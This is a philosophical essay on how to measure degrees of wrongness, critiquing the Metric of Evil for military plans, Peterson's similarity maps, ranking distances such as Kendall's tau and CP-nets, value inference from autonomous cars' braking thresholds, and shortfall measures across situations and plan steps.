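To set the weights and exponents, the researchers asked 35 experts for their judgements. Twenty were Army officers, non-commissioned officers or Army civilians, and fifteen were religious professionals or academics. Each expert read two of four historical case studies, then rated one side's actions against another's on a five-point scale from "much more evil" to "much less evil", with "equally evil" in the middle. The two sides could come from the same case, such as the United States and the Taliban in Operation Enduring Freedom, or from different cases, such as the Cuban communists in the Bay of Pigs and the United States in Afghanistan.

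The researchers converted both the experts' ratings and the metric's results into numbers from −2 to 2. A result matched an expert's rating if the two numbers had the same sign, and the metric's agreement score was the share of comparisons that matched. They then adjusted the weights and exponents step by step until the score stopped rising.

This procedure tests only the order of the actions. If an expert thought one action much more evil than another and the metric scored it only slightly worse, the two still counted as agreeing. A good agreement score therefore gives no reason to trust the metric when it scores one action as twice as evil as another.

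The researchers fitted the metric twice, once requiring every weight to be above zero and once allowing weights of zero. The second version agreed better with the experts. It gave 90 per cent of the weight to non-combatants killed, 7 per cent to non-combatants captured or missing, and 3 per cent to enemy soldiers captured or missing. It gave no weight to anything else, including wounded civilians and major violations of international law.

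| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians killed | 25 | 16 |
| Civilians wounded | 0 | 100 |
| Evil, all weights above zero (*D* = 0.85) | 4.6 | 7.2 |
| Evil, weights allowed to fall to zero (*D* = 0.5) | 4.5 | 3.6 |

If all the harms are equally intentional, the two versions differ on which plan is the lesser evil. On the second version, plan B would still be the lesser evil even if it wounded a million people.

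Reed and Jones suggest that some consequences usually thought relevant may distort ethical judgements, since the metric did better without them. A simpler explanation is that the researchers had more weights to choose from. Allowing zero weights can only improve the best possible fit to the same data. With 27 weights and four case studies, some of the improvement may be due to chance features of those cases. Reed and Jones acknowledge that the dominance of civilian deaths may result from the choice of cases and the small number of experts.

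They also write that the 90 per cent weight means civilian deaths account for 90 per cent of an action's evil. That isn't generally true, because the share depends on the numbers involved. If an action kills one civilian and captures a hundred, all with the same degree of intent, the deaths contribute 0.9 and the captures 0.07 × 10 = 0.7, so the deaths account for 56 per cent.

#### Less evil but still wrong

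The most important limit Reed and Jones describe is that the metric only ranks actions. A commander who uses it to compare two atrocities will learn which is worse, but not that both are impermissible. Reed and Jones chose this design because they assumed the commander would carry out one of the plans being compared.

Reed and Jones suggest using clear examples to get verdicts from the ranking. If experts could agree on examples of permissible and impermissible actions, any action less evil than a permissible example would be permissible, and any action at least as evil as an impermissible example would be impermissible.

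However, this leaves out the agent's other options. Suppose a commander rightly attacks an essential target, foreseeing that four civilians will die, because no other plan would work. Another commander attacks a similar target and foreseeably kills three civilians, although an equally effective plan would have killed nobody. The second attack is less evil by the metric, but it is wrong because the commander rejected the plan that would have killed nobody. Comparing the two attacks can't reveal this.

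The other limits mostly concern the judgements behind the metric. Some experts, especially those with a background in psychology or ethics, found the definition of evil hard to use, and some used their own instead. If the experts were judging different things, it is unclear what the fitted weights measure. The metric also leaves out motives and political context, and its weights reflect the values of the people who supplied the ratings. Its results come without explanations, so a commander who doubts one has nothing to check it against. The researchers built prototype software but declined to call the metric suitable for practical use.

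### From consequences to principles

*A principles-based model of ethical considerations in military decision making* (Reed, Petty and colleagues, 2016) replaced the 27 consequences with four principles: not harming civilians, using force only when necessary, keeping damage proportionate, and fighting only with a reasonable prospect of success. The new model favours the plan with the lower weighted sum of violations.

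The weights come from a survey that used six scenarios, one for each pair of principles. In one, a country can retake a village with a ground assault that causes about 700 civilian casualties, or it can bomb a military base across the border, which causes about 5,000 casualties, nearly all of them enemy soldiers and none of them civilians. The ground assault violates the principle about civilians, and the air strike violates proportionality. Of the 141 respondents, 51 had military expertise, 35 had expertise in the humanities or related work, and 55 had neither.

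Reed and colleagues measured agreement with a statistic called Goodman and Kruskal's gamma:

γ = (*C* − *D*) ÷ (*C* + *D*)

Here *C* is the number of judgements on which two raters agree and *D* the number on which they disagree, so γ runs from −1 to 1. They repeatedly split the experts at random into two halves and compared everyone else, including the other half, with the first. Each γ can be converted into a percentage of judgements on which the raters agreed:

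| Compared with the experts | γ | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| New model, with fitted weights | −0.065 | 47% |
| Metric of Evil, with weights fitted again | −0.244 | 38% |
| Other experts | −0.252 | 37% |
| Non-experts | −0.259 | 37% |
| Random answers | −0.273 | 36% |
| New model, counting only harm to civilians | −0.378 | 31% |
| New model, with equal weights | −0.644 | 18% |

The experts agreed with one another hardly more often than with random answers. The fitted model did better than the experts, but its answers were not necessarily better judgments. If 60 per cent of a group favours one plan and 40 per cent the other, someone who always sides with the majority agrees with 60 per cent of the group. Two members chosen at random agree only 52 per cent of the time, since 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. A model fitted to the whole group can therefore agree with the group more often than most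 of its members do, by predicting the majority view.

The fitted weights were 1.00 for not harming civilians, 0.65 for necessity, 0.25 for proportionality and 0 for prospect of success. Each plan in the scenarios violates just one principle, so if a violation counts as 1 and compliance as 0, the model's answer depends only on which of two weights is larger. Weights of 1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0 would then have given the same six answers, so the fitted weights are less precise than they look.

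Reed and colleagues conclude that harm to civilians matters but doesn't overwhelm everything else, but their results are weak evidence for this. The fitted model avoids harming civilians in all three scenarios where that is an issue. If violations are all or nothing, harming civilians outweighs violating the other three principles together, by 1.00 to 0.90. The version that counted only harm to civilians did badly at least partly because it doesn't rank the options in the other three scenarios, where most experts had a preference.

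The same survey also changed the weights in the Metric of Evil to 51 per cent for civilian casualties and about 40 per cent for destroyed utilities on the commander's own side. A commander using these weights in 2016 would have weighed harms very differently from one using the earlier weights, although both sets came from expert judgements.

One response to such disagreement is to stop asking people for weights. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (Akay, Tolley and Abbass, 2025) proposes weighting each ethical attribute by how much it varies across simulated situations. On their reasoning, if casualties are high in every scenario, they vary little and should count for less. But suppose one plan kills about 90 civilians in every simulation and another kills about 10. Casualties hardly vary between situations under either plan, yet a commander needs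 to know the difference between the plans. Akay and colleagues assume that people have already built the importance of each attribute into its scale, but a low weight could still cancel out that importance.

### Distance between cases

Peterson, who argues that actions can be partly right, proposes a method based on Aristotle's idea that we should treat like cases alike. In *The Ethics of Technology* (2017), he represents likeness as distance on a map, so people don't have to weigh consequences or principles. He credits the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, who represents concepts as regions of a space, with inspiring the method.

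The method has five main steps:

1. Collect some cases in which there is little doubt about what ought to be done and why, and identify the principle that best explains each judgement.
2. Ask people how morally similar each pair of cases is, including cases they are unsure about, on a scale from 0 (fully similar) to 7 (not similar at all).
3. Turn the ratings into a map on which similar cases are close together.
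4. Mark a *paradigm case*, or most typical case, for each principle.
5. Apply to each new case the principle whose paradigm case is nearest.

Peterson uses five principles, which concern costs and benefits, precaution, sustainability, autonomy and fairness. His paradigm case for autonomy is the "Great Firewall of China", the Chinese government's system of internet censorship. A paradigm case for costs and benefits is the choice of which safety improvements to make to cars.

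The third step uses *multidimensional scaling*, a statistical technique that positions the cases so that the distances between them match the ratings as closely as possible. If three cases are all rated 2 apart, they form a triangle with equal sides, which fits perfectly on a flat map but not on a line. Other ratings fit no map. If the first case is rated 1 from the second, the second 1 from the third, and the first 7 from the third, the ratings break the triangle inequality, so the technique has to distort some of them.

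The axes of the map have no meaning until the researcher interprets them. Shea (2019), in *Martin Peterson. The Ethics of Technology*, reports that Peterson interpreted his axes as roughly representing freedom, uncertainty and time. Shea would have liked more argument for this interpretation.

Suppose the paradigm case for costs and benefits is at 0 on a line and the paradigm case for autonomy, the Great Firewall, is at 6. A new case at 2 is closer to the cost-benefit paradigm, so the cost-benefit principle alone decides it. A case at 4 falls under autonomy alone. The distance determines which principle applies, not how wrong an action is. An action in a case at 5 is not more seriously wrong than one in a case at 4 merely because its case is closer to the Great Firewall.

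A small change near the boundary can have a large effect, since autonomy has no weight in a case at 2.9 and all the weight in a case at 3.1. Peterson softens this by allowing a principle to have several equally important paradigm cases. If autonomy has one at 6 and another at 4, the first puts the boundary at 3 and the second puts it at 2, so both principles apply to a case at 2.5. If the principles recommend different actions, Peterson holds that each action is right to some degree and wrong to some degree.

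#### Similar in what respect?

Shrader-Frechette, in her review *The Ethics of Technology*, objects that people can't judge how morally similar two cases are without knowing in what respect to compare them. One person may be thinking of catastrophic consequences and another of fairness. If the first rates a pair at 1 and the second rates it at 7, the average of 4 describes neither judgement. Lokhorst (2018), in the review *Martin Peterson*, also asks in what respect the cases should be compared.

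Peterson asks why we should expect people to compare cases accurately along dimensions chosen in advance. Shrader-Frechette replies that if they can't, we have even less reason to trust their comparisons when nobody has specified the dimensions. Her reply may be too strong, because people can often see that two faces are alike without being able to say how. But we can usually check independently whether two faces belong to the same family, and we have no similar way to check whether the map shows moral likeness.

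The deeper problem is that a single feature can make a decisive moral difference between two otherwise similar cases. Suppose two drug trials have the same risks and benefits, but the participants in one have consented and those in the other don't know they are in a trial. If people judge overall resemblance, the trials will be close together on the map, and the cost-benefit principle may govern both. If people instead place them far apart because one lacks consent, they have already made the moral judgement the map was supposed to help them reach.

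The descriptions of the cases can also affect the result. According to Shrader-Frechette, they were only 100 to 200 words long, and the one about greenhouse gases covered only sustainability. She thinks respondents might have chosen other principles too if that description had mentioned the costs and benefits of cutting emissions or the unfairness to poorer countries. Even so, Shea reports that only 41 per cent of the professional philosophers applied the sustainability principle to a climate case that Peterson regards as a paradigm case for that principle.

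The location of a paradigm case also depends on which examples a researcher collects. Peterson allows researchers either to choose a case that seems most typical or to average the positions of several cases that clearly fall under the principle. Suppose three autonomy cases are at 5, 6 and 7, so that their average is 6 and the boundary with costs and benefits is at 3. If a researcher adds two more clear autonomy cases, both at 9, the average moves to 7.2 and the boundary to 3.6. A case at 3.4 that used to fall under autonomy now falls under costs and benefits, although nothing about the case has changed.

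Adding a principle has a similar effect, because its paradigm case takes over part of the regions that belonged to neighbouring principles. Peterson claims that his five principles are necessary and jointly sufficient for the ethics of technology. Lokhorst points out that four or six principles would divide the map just as well, so the method does not support the number five.

Shea concludes that people are still weighing, though in a new form, because they must decide which paradigm case is nearest and how to describe the case. That seems right, and the map is more useful for showing where people's judgements differ than for replacing them.

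### Distance between rankings

Another approach compares a whole ranking of options with an ethical one. The simplest measure is *Kendall's tau distance*, the number of pairs of options that appear in opposite orders in the two rankings. Four options form six pairs, so the distance runs from 0, for identical rankings, to 6, for reversed ones. The related correlation, τ, is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Without ties, this is the same formula as gamma.

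Unlike a shortfall, this is a distance in the strict sense, because it meets all three conditions for a metric.

Suppose an agent has a friend in mild pain who would like to go to hospital. An acceptable ethical ranking, from best to worst, might be:

1. take the main road;
2. take a side road, which is a minute slower;
3. stay at home;
4. drive along the pavement, killing a pedestrian.

The table compares four agents with this ranking. For the last column, the options' degrees of wrongness are 0, 1, 20 and 1,000, and each reversed pair counts as the difference in wrongness between its two options.

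| Agent's ranking, best first | Pairs reversed | τ | Weighted distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side road, main road, home, pavement | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Main road, side road, pavement, home | 1 | 0.67 | 980 |
| Home, side road, main road, pavement | 3 | 0 | 40 |
| Pavement, main road, side road, home | 3 | 0 | 2,979 |

Kendall's distance counts the pairs of options that an agent ranks in the opposite order from the ethical ranking, regardless of how serious each reversal is. An agent with a harmless preference for the side road and an agent that would rather kill a pedestrian than leave a friend in mild pain have each reversed one pair, so the distance is 1 for both. The distance is also the same for an agent that would rather stay at home and one whose first choice is to kill somebody.

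Weighting the pairs solves this problem, but it requires cardinal degrees of wrongness. An ordinal ranking was attractive partly because it didn't need them.

The distance also does not account for which options an agent is likely to face. The second agent takes the main road whenever it can and is dangerous only when both roads are closed. If that almost never happens, the agent may behave well for years, and someone watching its actions would see no difference between its ranking and the ethical one.

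#### Conditional preferences

Ranking every option separately becomes impractical when options have many features. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 options and 523,776 pairs to compare. A *CP-net*, or conditional preference network, describes preferences more compactly by specifying which value of each feature an agent prefers, other things being equal. That preference can depend on the values of other features. Andrea Loreggia, Nicholas Mattei, Francesca Rossi and Brent Venable have worked on measuring the distance between an agent's preferences and an ethical ordering when both are represented as CP-nets.

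Suppose a car can take a main road or a street with a school, and can drive fast or slowly within the legal limits. An ethical CP-net might prefer the main road at either speed, fast driving on the main road, and slow driving past the school. Together these preferences rank all four options:

main road fast, main road slow, school street slow, school street fast

Suppose a car has the same preferences, except that it would rather drive fast than slowly past the school. This reverses the last two options. Its preferences also no longer determine whether driving slowly on the main road is better than driving fast past the school, because these options differ in both speed and route and no chain of its preferences connects them. If we count the reversal as one disagreement and the undetermined pair as half, the distance from the ethical ordering is 1.5.

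A second car drives slowly past the school but prefers to drive slowly on the main road too. Its preferences reverse the order of the first two options and don't determine whether driving fast on the main road is better than driving slowly past the school. Its distance is also 1.5. A designer who let cars follow their own preferences whenever the distance was below 2 would approve both cars, although the first would endanger children and the second would only waste time.

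### Inferring values from behaviour

These comparisons assume that we know an agent's preferences. Bontempi (2025), in *Ethics2vec*, tries to infer them from the agent's actions and represents them as a vector (a list of numbers) that people can compare with their own values.

The simplest case is a car that must decide whether to brake for an object that may be a pedestrian or an empty bag. Its software gives the object a score and brakes if the score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the car brake for more pedestrians but also for more bags. If the designer chose the threshold to minimise the average loss, the two effects must balance at that point. One can then work out how bad the designer took each mistake to be:

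loss from a needless stop ÷ loss from failing to brake for a pedestrian = slope × (share of pedestrians ÷ share of bags)

The slope is the increase in the proportion of pedestrians the car brakes for, divided by the increase in the proportion of bags it brakes for, when the threshold falls slightly.

Suppose that 1 per cent of 100,000 objects are pedestrians and the rest are bags. A slightly lower threshold would make the car brake for another 0.1 per cent of the pedestrians and 0.2 per cent of the bags, which is one more pedestrian and 198 more bags. If the current threshold is optimal, failing to brake for a pedestrian counts as much as 198 needless stops.

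Bontempi tested the idea on 20 simulated agents with different ratios between the two losses, and recovered the ratios from the agents' decisions. But the designer of each simulated agent really had minimised the average loss. A real threshold might result from a bad estimate or a programming error, and the calculation would still produce a ratio, though one that reflected nobody's values.

The ratio also changes with the surroundings. Bontempi imagines a car trained in the Arizona desert and then used in central Naples. If pedestrians now make up 10 per cent of the objects and the slope stays the same, the slightly lower threshold would make the car brake for ten more pedestrians and 180 more bags. With the same software, failing to brake for a pedestrian now counts as much as only 18 needless stops. Bontempi infers that a driver in Naples who accepts the car's behaviour implicitly gives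 human life less weight than the car's designers did. That inference would be fair for a driver who knew the error rates, but most drivers don't, so their acceptance reveals little about how they value lives.

The vector is a poor basis for measuring distance because it contains the two rates of change rather than their ratio. If the software's score ran from 0 to 100 instead of from 0 to 1, both rates would be a hundred times smaller, so two cars that always made the same decisions could have vectors that are far apart, even though the ratio would be the same for both.

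Bontempi extends the method to continuous choices, such as a car's speed, by asking how a small change would affect several risks. Suppose that driving slightly faster would lower the chance of arriving late by 2 in 100 and raise the chance of an accident by 1 in 100,000. If the speed is optimal and these are the only two risks, an accident counts 2,000 times as much as arriving late. But if the passengers' discomfort and the chance of a fine also matter, there are four weights and only one condition on them, so many sets of values would fit the same behaviour, including some that give accidents very little weight.

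## Comparing wrongs across situations

A measure of wrongness can mean different things in different situations. Similarly, the ratio that Bontempi infers from a car's behaviour changes between Arizona and Naples, although the car's software stays the same. When two people had different options, their scores can show that one did a more serious wrong than the other only if the measure means the same thing in both choices.

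### Degrees defined by pairs

Ted Lockhart proposed a definition of degrees of rightness in *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000). As Peterson quotes it, one option has a greater degree of rightness than another in a situation if and only if the first would be right and the second wrong if they were the agent's only options. In the drowning case, an agent whose only options were to save six people or none would be right to save six and wrong to save none. Saving six is therefore more right than saving none, and saving ten is more right than either.

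The definition requires only verdicts on pairs of options, not numbers. It gives a complete ranking for a maximiser, but can fail to do so when morality permits several options. In the case of the burning house with two children, the rescuer may stay outside to avoid the burns but must save both children if they go in. If the only options were to save one child or stay outside, both would be permissible, so neither is more right than the other. The same is true of saving both children and staying outside. Yet saving both is more right than saving one. Staying outside is level with two options that are not level with each other, so the definition can't rank all three on one scale.

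Brown (2016), in *The rightest theory of degrees of rightness*, objected that Lockhart's definition can't compare actions in different situations. Using a phone in a cinema may be wrong, but it is much less wrong than using one while driving a heavy lorry and causing a major accident. The definition implies only that, in each situation, using the phone is less right than not using it.

Imagining a single choice that contains both actions does not reliably extend the definition, because the new choice can leave out the alternatives that made an action wrong. The method gives the right answer for the phones, since someone who had to use a phone either in the cinema or at the wheel ought to use it in the cinema. But suppose one crew saves six of the ten people it could have saved, and another saves all five people within its reach. In a choice between saving six and saving five, saving six would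 be right. The method therefore ranks the first crew's action as more right, although that crew let four people die and the second did nothing wrong.

Brown later developed a more general account, which Peterson says fits well with John Stuart Mill's claim that actions are right "in proportion as they tend to promote happiness". Taken literally, Mill's claim implies that an action producing half as much happiness as the best option is half right, though Peterson thinks Mill didn't mean it literally. Hurka notes in *More Seriously Wrong, More Importantly Right* that Brown uses "more right" to grade actions that fall short of being right, so the phrase is equivalent to Hurka's "less seriously wrong".

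### Three ways to measure a shortfall

Mill's sentence suggests dividing a shortfall by the value of the best option. A third possibility is to divide it by the range between the best option and the worst:

- raw shortfall = best − value of the option taken
- proportional shortfall = (best − value of the option taken) ÷ best
- range-normalised shortfall = (best − value of the option taken) ÷ (best − worst)

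Suppose one agent could save ten people but saves six, and another owes a child two sweets but gives one. Each could also have done nothing. Let a life count for 1 and a sweet for 0.0001.

| Measure | Saving six of ten people | Giving one sweet of two |
|---|---|---|
| Raw shortfall | 4 | 0.0001 |
| Proportional shortfall | 40% | 50% |
| Range-normalised shortfall | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Only the raw shortfall makes the rescue the graver wrong. Hurka rejects the proportional measure for this reason.

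The proportional measure does better when we compare an agent who saves nineteen people out of twenty with one who fails to save the only person in danger. Hurka accepts that these wrongs are equally serious, since each agent failed to save one person. Many people would judge the second agent more harshly, which fits the proportional shortfalls of 5 and 100 per cent. But they may be judging character rather than the wrong itself, since the agent who saved nineteen people showed far more concern for others. The proportional measure also implies that letting one person die when only one was in danger is a graver wrong than letting ninety-nine die out of two hundred, which is much harder to believe than Hurka's verdict.

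Its results also depend on where the scale starts. Suppose that ninety people are already safe on shore when the rescue begins. One can then describe the same choice in three ways:

| What the values count | Best | Saving six | Worst | Raw | Proportional | Range-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People rescued | 10 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 40% | 0.4 |
| People alive at the end | 100 | 96 | 90 | 4 | 4% | 0.4 |
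| Deaths, as negative values | 0 | −4 | −10 | 4 | Undefined | 0.4 |

Adding 90 to every value in the first row gives the second row, and subtracting 10 gives the third. These changes don't affect what happens to anyone, but the proportional shortfall is 40 per cent in the first row, 4 per cent in the second, and undefined in the third, where calculating it would mean dividing by zero.

A defender of the proportional measure could assign a value of zero to whatever would happen if the agent did nothing. That is reasonable for rescues. But when someone commits a murder, the best option was often to do nothing and leave the victim alone. The best option would then have a value of zero, and the measure could not grade the murder.

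The raw shortfall avoids both problems, but only under the example's assumption that a sweet is worth one ten-thousandth of a life. This measure needs a common unit of value for both situations. The proportional measure needs a true zero in each situation but no common unit, and the range-normalised measure needs neither.

Hurka's method of measuring duties provides a common unit for comparing wrongs that break different kinds of duty. Suppose the threshold at which saving lives justifies killing an innocent person is twenty lives. Killing an innocent person for no good reason is then as serious as failing to save twenty people, and someone who lets thirty people drown so as not to miss a television programme therefore does a graver wrong than a murderer. Some people would accept that. Others might reply that the threshold applies only to whether saving lives justifies killing, and was never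 meant for comparing a killing in one place with a failed rescue in another.

### A common top score hides the stakes

Since the range-normalised measure needs no common unit, it is tempting to use it for comparing very different choices. It gives the best option 0 and the worst 1 in every situation. But any measure that gives the worst option the same top score everywhere ignores how much is at stake, at least in choices between two options. The proof is short:

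1. Suppose a measure gives the worst option in every situation a score of 1, provided that another option is better.
2. Take a choice between two options, where the better one is worth *k* more than the other.
3. By the first step, someone who takes the worse option scores 1.
4. This is true whatever *k* is, so the score is the same whether *k* is the value of one sweet or of a million lives.

The problem arises with Brown's phone users. If each could only use the phone or leave it alone, each took the worse of two options, so both score 1.

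When there are more than two options, a measure of this kind could let the stakes affect the scores of options between the best and the worst, but this would not help much. If a better option is never more wrong than a worse one in the same situation, no option can score above 1. Keeping both sweets would therefore be at least as wrong as saving only one person out of a million.

Any measure that takes account of the stakes needs a common unit of value across situations, whatever its formula. Suppose instead that we could choose the unit separately for each situation without affecting the scores. We could then multiply all the values in a choice about sweets until they matched those in a choice about lives. Since this would not change the scores, the two choices must have had the same scores from the start. To take account of the stakes, someone therefore has to decide how much a sweet is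 worth relative to a life.

This matters when averaging scores over many situations. *Bounded Morality* (2026) defines moral progress for agents with limited resources as a change to a strategy with lower expected *regret*. Regret is the shortfall of the action the agent's strategy selects in a given state of the world. Suppose an agent faces the rescue and the sweets equally often. Its old strategy saves all ten people but keeps both sweets, and its new strategy gives away both sweets but saves only six people.

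| Average regret | Old strategy | New strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.0001 | 2 |
| Normalised by range in each situation | 0.5 | 0.2 |

*Bounded Morality* uses the raw difference, which gives the sensible answer that the new strategy is much worse. Someone who normalised the regret in each situation before averaging would conclude that the agent had made moral progress.

Multiplying each normalised score by the range between the best and worst options restores the stakes, but this just gives the raw shortfall again. Normalising is still reasonable when the stakes should not count. For example, an instructor comparing two trainees' judgement may not want the result to depend on which of them happened to face the larger disaster. Lockhart also proposed treating rival moral theories equally. Sepielli (2006), in *Review of Ted Lockhart, Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences*, objects that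 the theories may have different amounts at stake.

### Options that nobody takes

All three measures compare the chosen option with options the agent rejected, so adding an option can change the score even if nobody would take it. The table shows what happens to the score for saving six people when the agent in the original rescue has one more option.

| Option added | Raw | Proportional | Range-normalised |
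|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 40% | 0.4 |
| Save eight | 4 | 40% | 0.4 |
| Save twelve, by reaching two more people | 6 | 50% | 0.5 |
| Save nobody and sink another boat, killing thirty | 4 | 40% | 0.1 |

Adding an option better than any already available raises all three scores, but adding one worse than any already available affects only the range-normalised score. This is a serious fault in that measure, because people can nearly always do something dreadful. If the option set includes every atrocity a person could commit, most ordinary wrongs will score close to zero. Limiting the set to options that someone thought worth listing makes the score depend on who made the list.

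The raw shortfall doesn't have this fault. *Maximin Safety* (2015) describes the same property of regret in decision theory. Adding a *dominated* option, which is no better in any state than one already available, never changes the regret of the others. An offer to burn a ten-dollar bill, for instance, should not affect your choice between two other things. Gustafsson shows that his measures, which also take difficulty into account, have a similar property. An extra option changes nothing if an existing option is at least as easy and has results at least as good. On his area formula, however, any other extra option increases the wrongness of every action with worse results than its own, so adding the option to save eight would matter if it were easier than saving ten.

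Whether a better option *should* make an action more wrong is more controversial. The argument in favor is that extra options can make a right action wrong. Saving six people, for example, is right if the boat holds only six but wrong if it holds ten. It would be odd if extra options could do this but could not also make a wrong action worse.

The case against comparing wrongs by raw shortfall is that two agents may do exactly the same thing, for the same reasons and with the same results, and still have very different shortfalls. Suppose two donors each save ten lives. One could have saved twelve, and the other, who is much richer, could have saved a thousand. Their raw shortfalls are 2 and 990. If someone lets ten people drown and could have saved them all, the shortfall is 10, so the second donor's wrong would be ninety-nine times as serious, which few people would accept.

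Part of this objection is about how much morality demands. If people may keep much of their wealth, one should measure each donor's shortfall from the least he or she was permitted to give, and the rich donor's wrong will be much smaller or will disappear. But if both donors gave less than they were required to, and the rich donor fell further short, the difference remains. It then seems reasonable to accept the difference, since the rich donor failed to save a larger number of people whom he or she had a duty to save.

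The option set must also exclude actions that the agent could perform only by luck. Suppose a shop is selling a lottery ticket that will win enough to save a thousand lives. If "buy the winning ticket and give away the prize" were an option, everyone who walked past the shop would have a shortfall of a thousand lives. Gustafsson avoids this by counting only *securable* options, which the agent can't fail to carry out after choosing them. Buying the winning ticket isn't securable, but buying a ticket without knowing whether it will win is, and one can value that option by the odds of winning.

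Extra options also cause problems when agents use a shortfall to decide under uncertainty. Suppose a crew can follow plan A or plan B and wants to minimize its largest possible shortfall. The number of people each plan saves depends on the tide. Later the crew discovers plan C.

| Plan | Saved at high tide | Saved at low tide | Largest shortfall without C | Largest shortfall with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
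| A | 6 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 8 | Not available | 6 |

The crew should follow A before it discovers plan C and B afterwards, even though C doesn't affect how many people A and B would save. This switch is hard to justify. The crew can avoid the problem by minimising its *expected* shortfall instead. If the two tides are equally likely, A has a lower expected shortfall than B both before and after the crew discovers C. Adding C raises the expected shortfall of A and B by the same amount, so it can't change their order.

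### One act or many

Two people can agree about the options and values and still get different totals if they count actions differently. One fitted version of the Metric of Evil raises the amount of each harm to the power of 0.5. If we ignore weights and intentions, an attack that kills a hundred people scores √100 = 10. Ten attacks that each kill ten people score a total of 10 × √10, or about 31.6, although the number of deaths is the same.

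| Exponent | One attack killing 100 | Ten attacks killing 10 each | 100 attacks killing one each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 31.6 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |

A commander can lower the total score by combining many small attacks into one massacre if the exponent is below 1, or by dividing a massacre into many small attacks if it is above 1. Only an exponent of 1 gives the same total either way. More generally, if the score for two harms together must always equal the sum of their separate scores, the score must grow in proportion to the harm. For example, two deaths must score twice as much as one, and three deaths three times as much.

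This affects a comparison between a war that one analyst scores as a whole and a war that another scores battle by battle, but not a comparison of two plans if the user always enters the total deaths for each.

The commander's persistence can't justify the higher score for the ten attacks, because the formula doesn't measure persistence. Someone who decides to kill ten times, with nine further chances to stop, may well be more blameworthy for it. But if a single order launched all ten attacks at once, an analyst who scored each attack separately would still get 31.6.

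Exponents may be more useful for describing how people react to harm. *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2026) presents a psychological formula that multiplies three factors, including one for harm, and raises the result to a power. An exponent below 1 represents a kind of numbness, and one above 1 represents a vigilance that makes even minor events cause outrage. On this interpretation, the exponent varies between cultures. If people feel only ten times as much outrage about a hundred deaths as about one, that describes their feelings and does not imply that the last victim had a weaker claim not to be killed than the first.

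### The steps of a plan

Counting also matters for failures to help, because people often fail in stages. Suppose a hundred people are in the water after a ferry sinks. A lifeboat crew could save them all, but it wastes an hour before setting off and can then reach only sixty. It turns back early and saves fifty.

The whole plan falls short by 100 − 50 = 50. To score the steps separately, one should compare each step with the best result still attainable when the crew took it. The late start lowers that result from 100 to 60, a shortfall of 40. The early return lowers it from 60 to 50, a shortfall of 10. Together they equal the whole plan's shortfall of 50.

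This works for any number of steps. Let *A*₀ be the best result attainable at the start, *A*₁ the best still attainable after the first step, and so on up to *A*ₙ, the actual result. Adding up the shortfalls gives:

(*A*₀ − *A*₁) + (*A*₁ − *A*₂) + … + (*A*ₙ₋₁ − *A*ₙ) = *A*₀ − *A*ₙ

The middle terms cancel, leaving only the first and last, so dividing a plan into more steps can't change the total. Comparing both steps with the original hundred would instead give shortfalls of 40 and 50. Their sum of 90 would double-count the forty people lost through the late start.

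The proof assumes that only the agent's choices change what is attainable. Suppose a storm breaks after the crew sets off and cuts the number of people the crew can save from 60 to 55. The early return then accounts for five deaths, so the crew's shortfalls add up to 45, and the storm accounts for the other five deaths. Scoring the steps separately is useful here because it distinguishes the crew's failures from its bad luck.

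Range-normalised scores don't add up in this way. If the worst possible result is that nobody survives, the late start scores 40 ÷ 100 = 0.4 and the early return scores 10 ÷ 60, or about 0.17. They add up to 0.57, but the plan as a whole scores 50 ÷ 100 = 0.5. The mismatch is much larger if the crew already has fifty people safely on board when it decides whether to go back for the last ten. The worst it can do then is return with fifty, so turning back scores 10 ÷ 10 = 1. The total is now 1.4, but no single plan can score more than 1.

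Adding the proportional shortfalls of the two steps also gives 0.57, but multiplying the remaining proportions gives the correct result. The late start left 60 per cent of the original hundred within reach, and the crew then saved about 83 per cent of those, so the whole plan saved 50 per cent.

Standards of "good enough" can also go wrong over several decisions. Suppose a standard permits any result within three lives of the best attainable one, and a crew makes three decisions that each lose three lives. Each decision is permissible when judged separately, so the scores add up to zero. But the crew has lost nine lives, six more than the standard allows for the whole plan.

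### What the agent could still have done

Adding up the steps requires knowing what is attainable at each one. Philosophers disagree about what is attainable for an agent who would fail to follow through on a good plan. In a 1986 example by Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book. He is the best person to review it and has enough time, but if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and never write the review. If he declined, someone less qualified would write an adequate one.

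*Possibilists* think he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action he could carry out over time. *Actualists* think he ought to decline, because they judge each option by what would in fact happen if he took it. Suppose his review would be worth 100, an adequate review 60 and no review 0.

| What the professor does | Shortfall for a possibilist | Shortfall for an actualist |
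|---|---|---|
| Declines | 40 | 0 |
| Accepts | 0 | 60 |
| Having accepted, doesn't write the review | 100 | 100 |
| Total if he accepts and doesn't write it | 100 | 160 |

On both views, not writing the review after accepting scores 100, because by then he can simply write it, and doing so would produce the best result.

The possibilist's scores add up to the shortfall of the whole plan, but the actualist's add up to 160, which is more than there was to lose. The actualist treats 60 as the best the professor can achieve when he receives the invitation, and 100 as the best after he accepts. The proof about steps assumed that the agent's own choices could never raise the best attainable result, so it doesn't apply to the actualist's scores.

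That makes possibilism more convenient for keeping track of wrongs, but it isn't a good reason to act on possibilism. The possibilist finds no fault with accepting, even though the professor can foresee that no review will follow and the book's author would be better off if the professor declined.

Actualism has the opposite weakness, since it can treat a refusal as a lesser wrong because the person refusing is lazy. Suppose a conscientious colleague declines the same invitation, though she would have written an excellent review if she had accepted. Her shortfall is 40 on either view. Under actualism, the professor's shortfall for the same refusal is 0, only because he would not have done the work.

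Gustafsson's restriction to securable options suggests an answer between the two. If the professor could ensure today that he writes the review, for example by agreeing to pay the editor a large sum for missing the deadline, then accepting and writing it would be a securable option, and declining would have a shortfall of 40. If nothing he could do or decide today would get the review written, declining would have a shortfall of 0, even though he would be able to write it when the time came.

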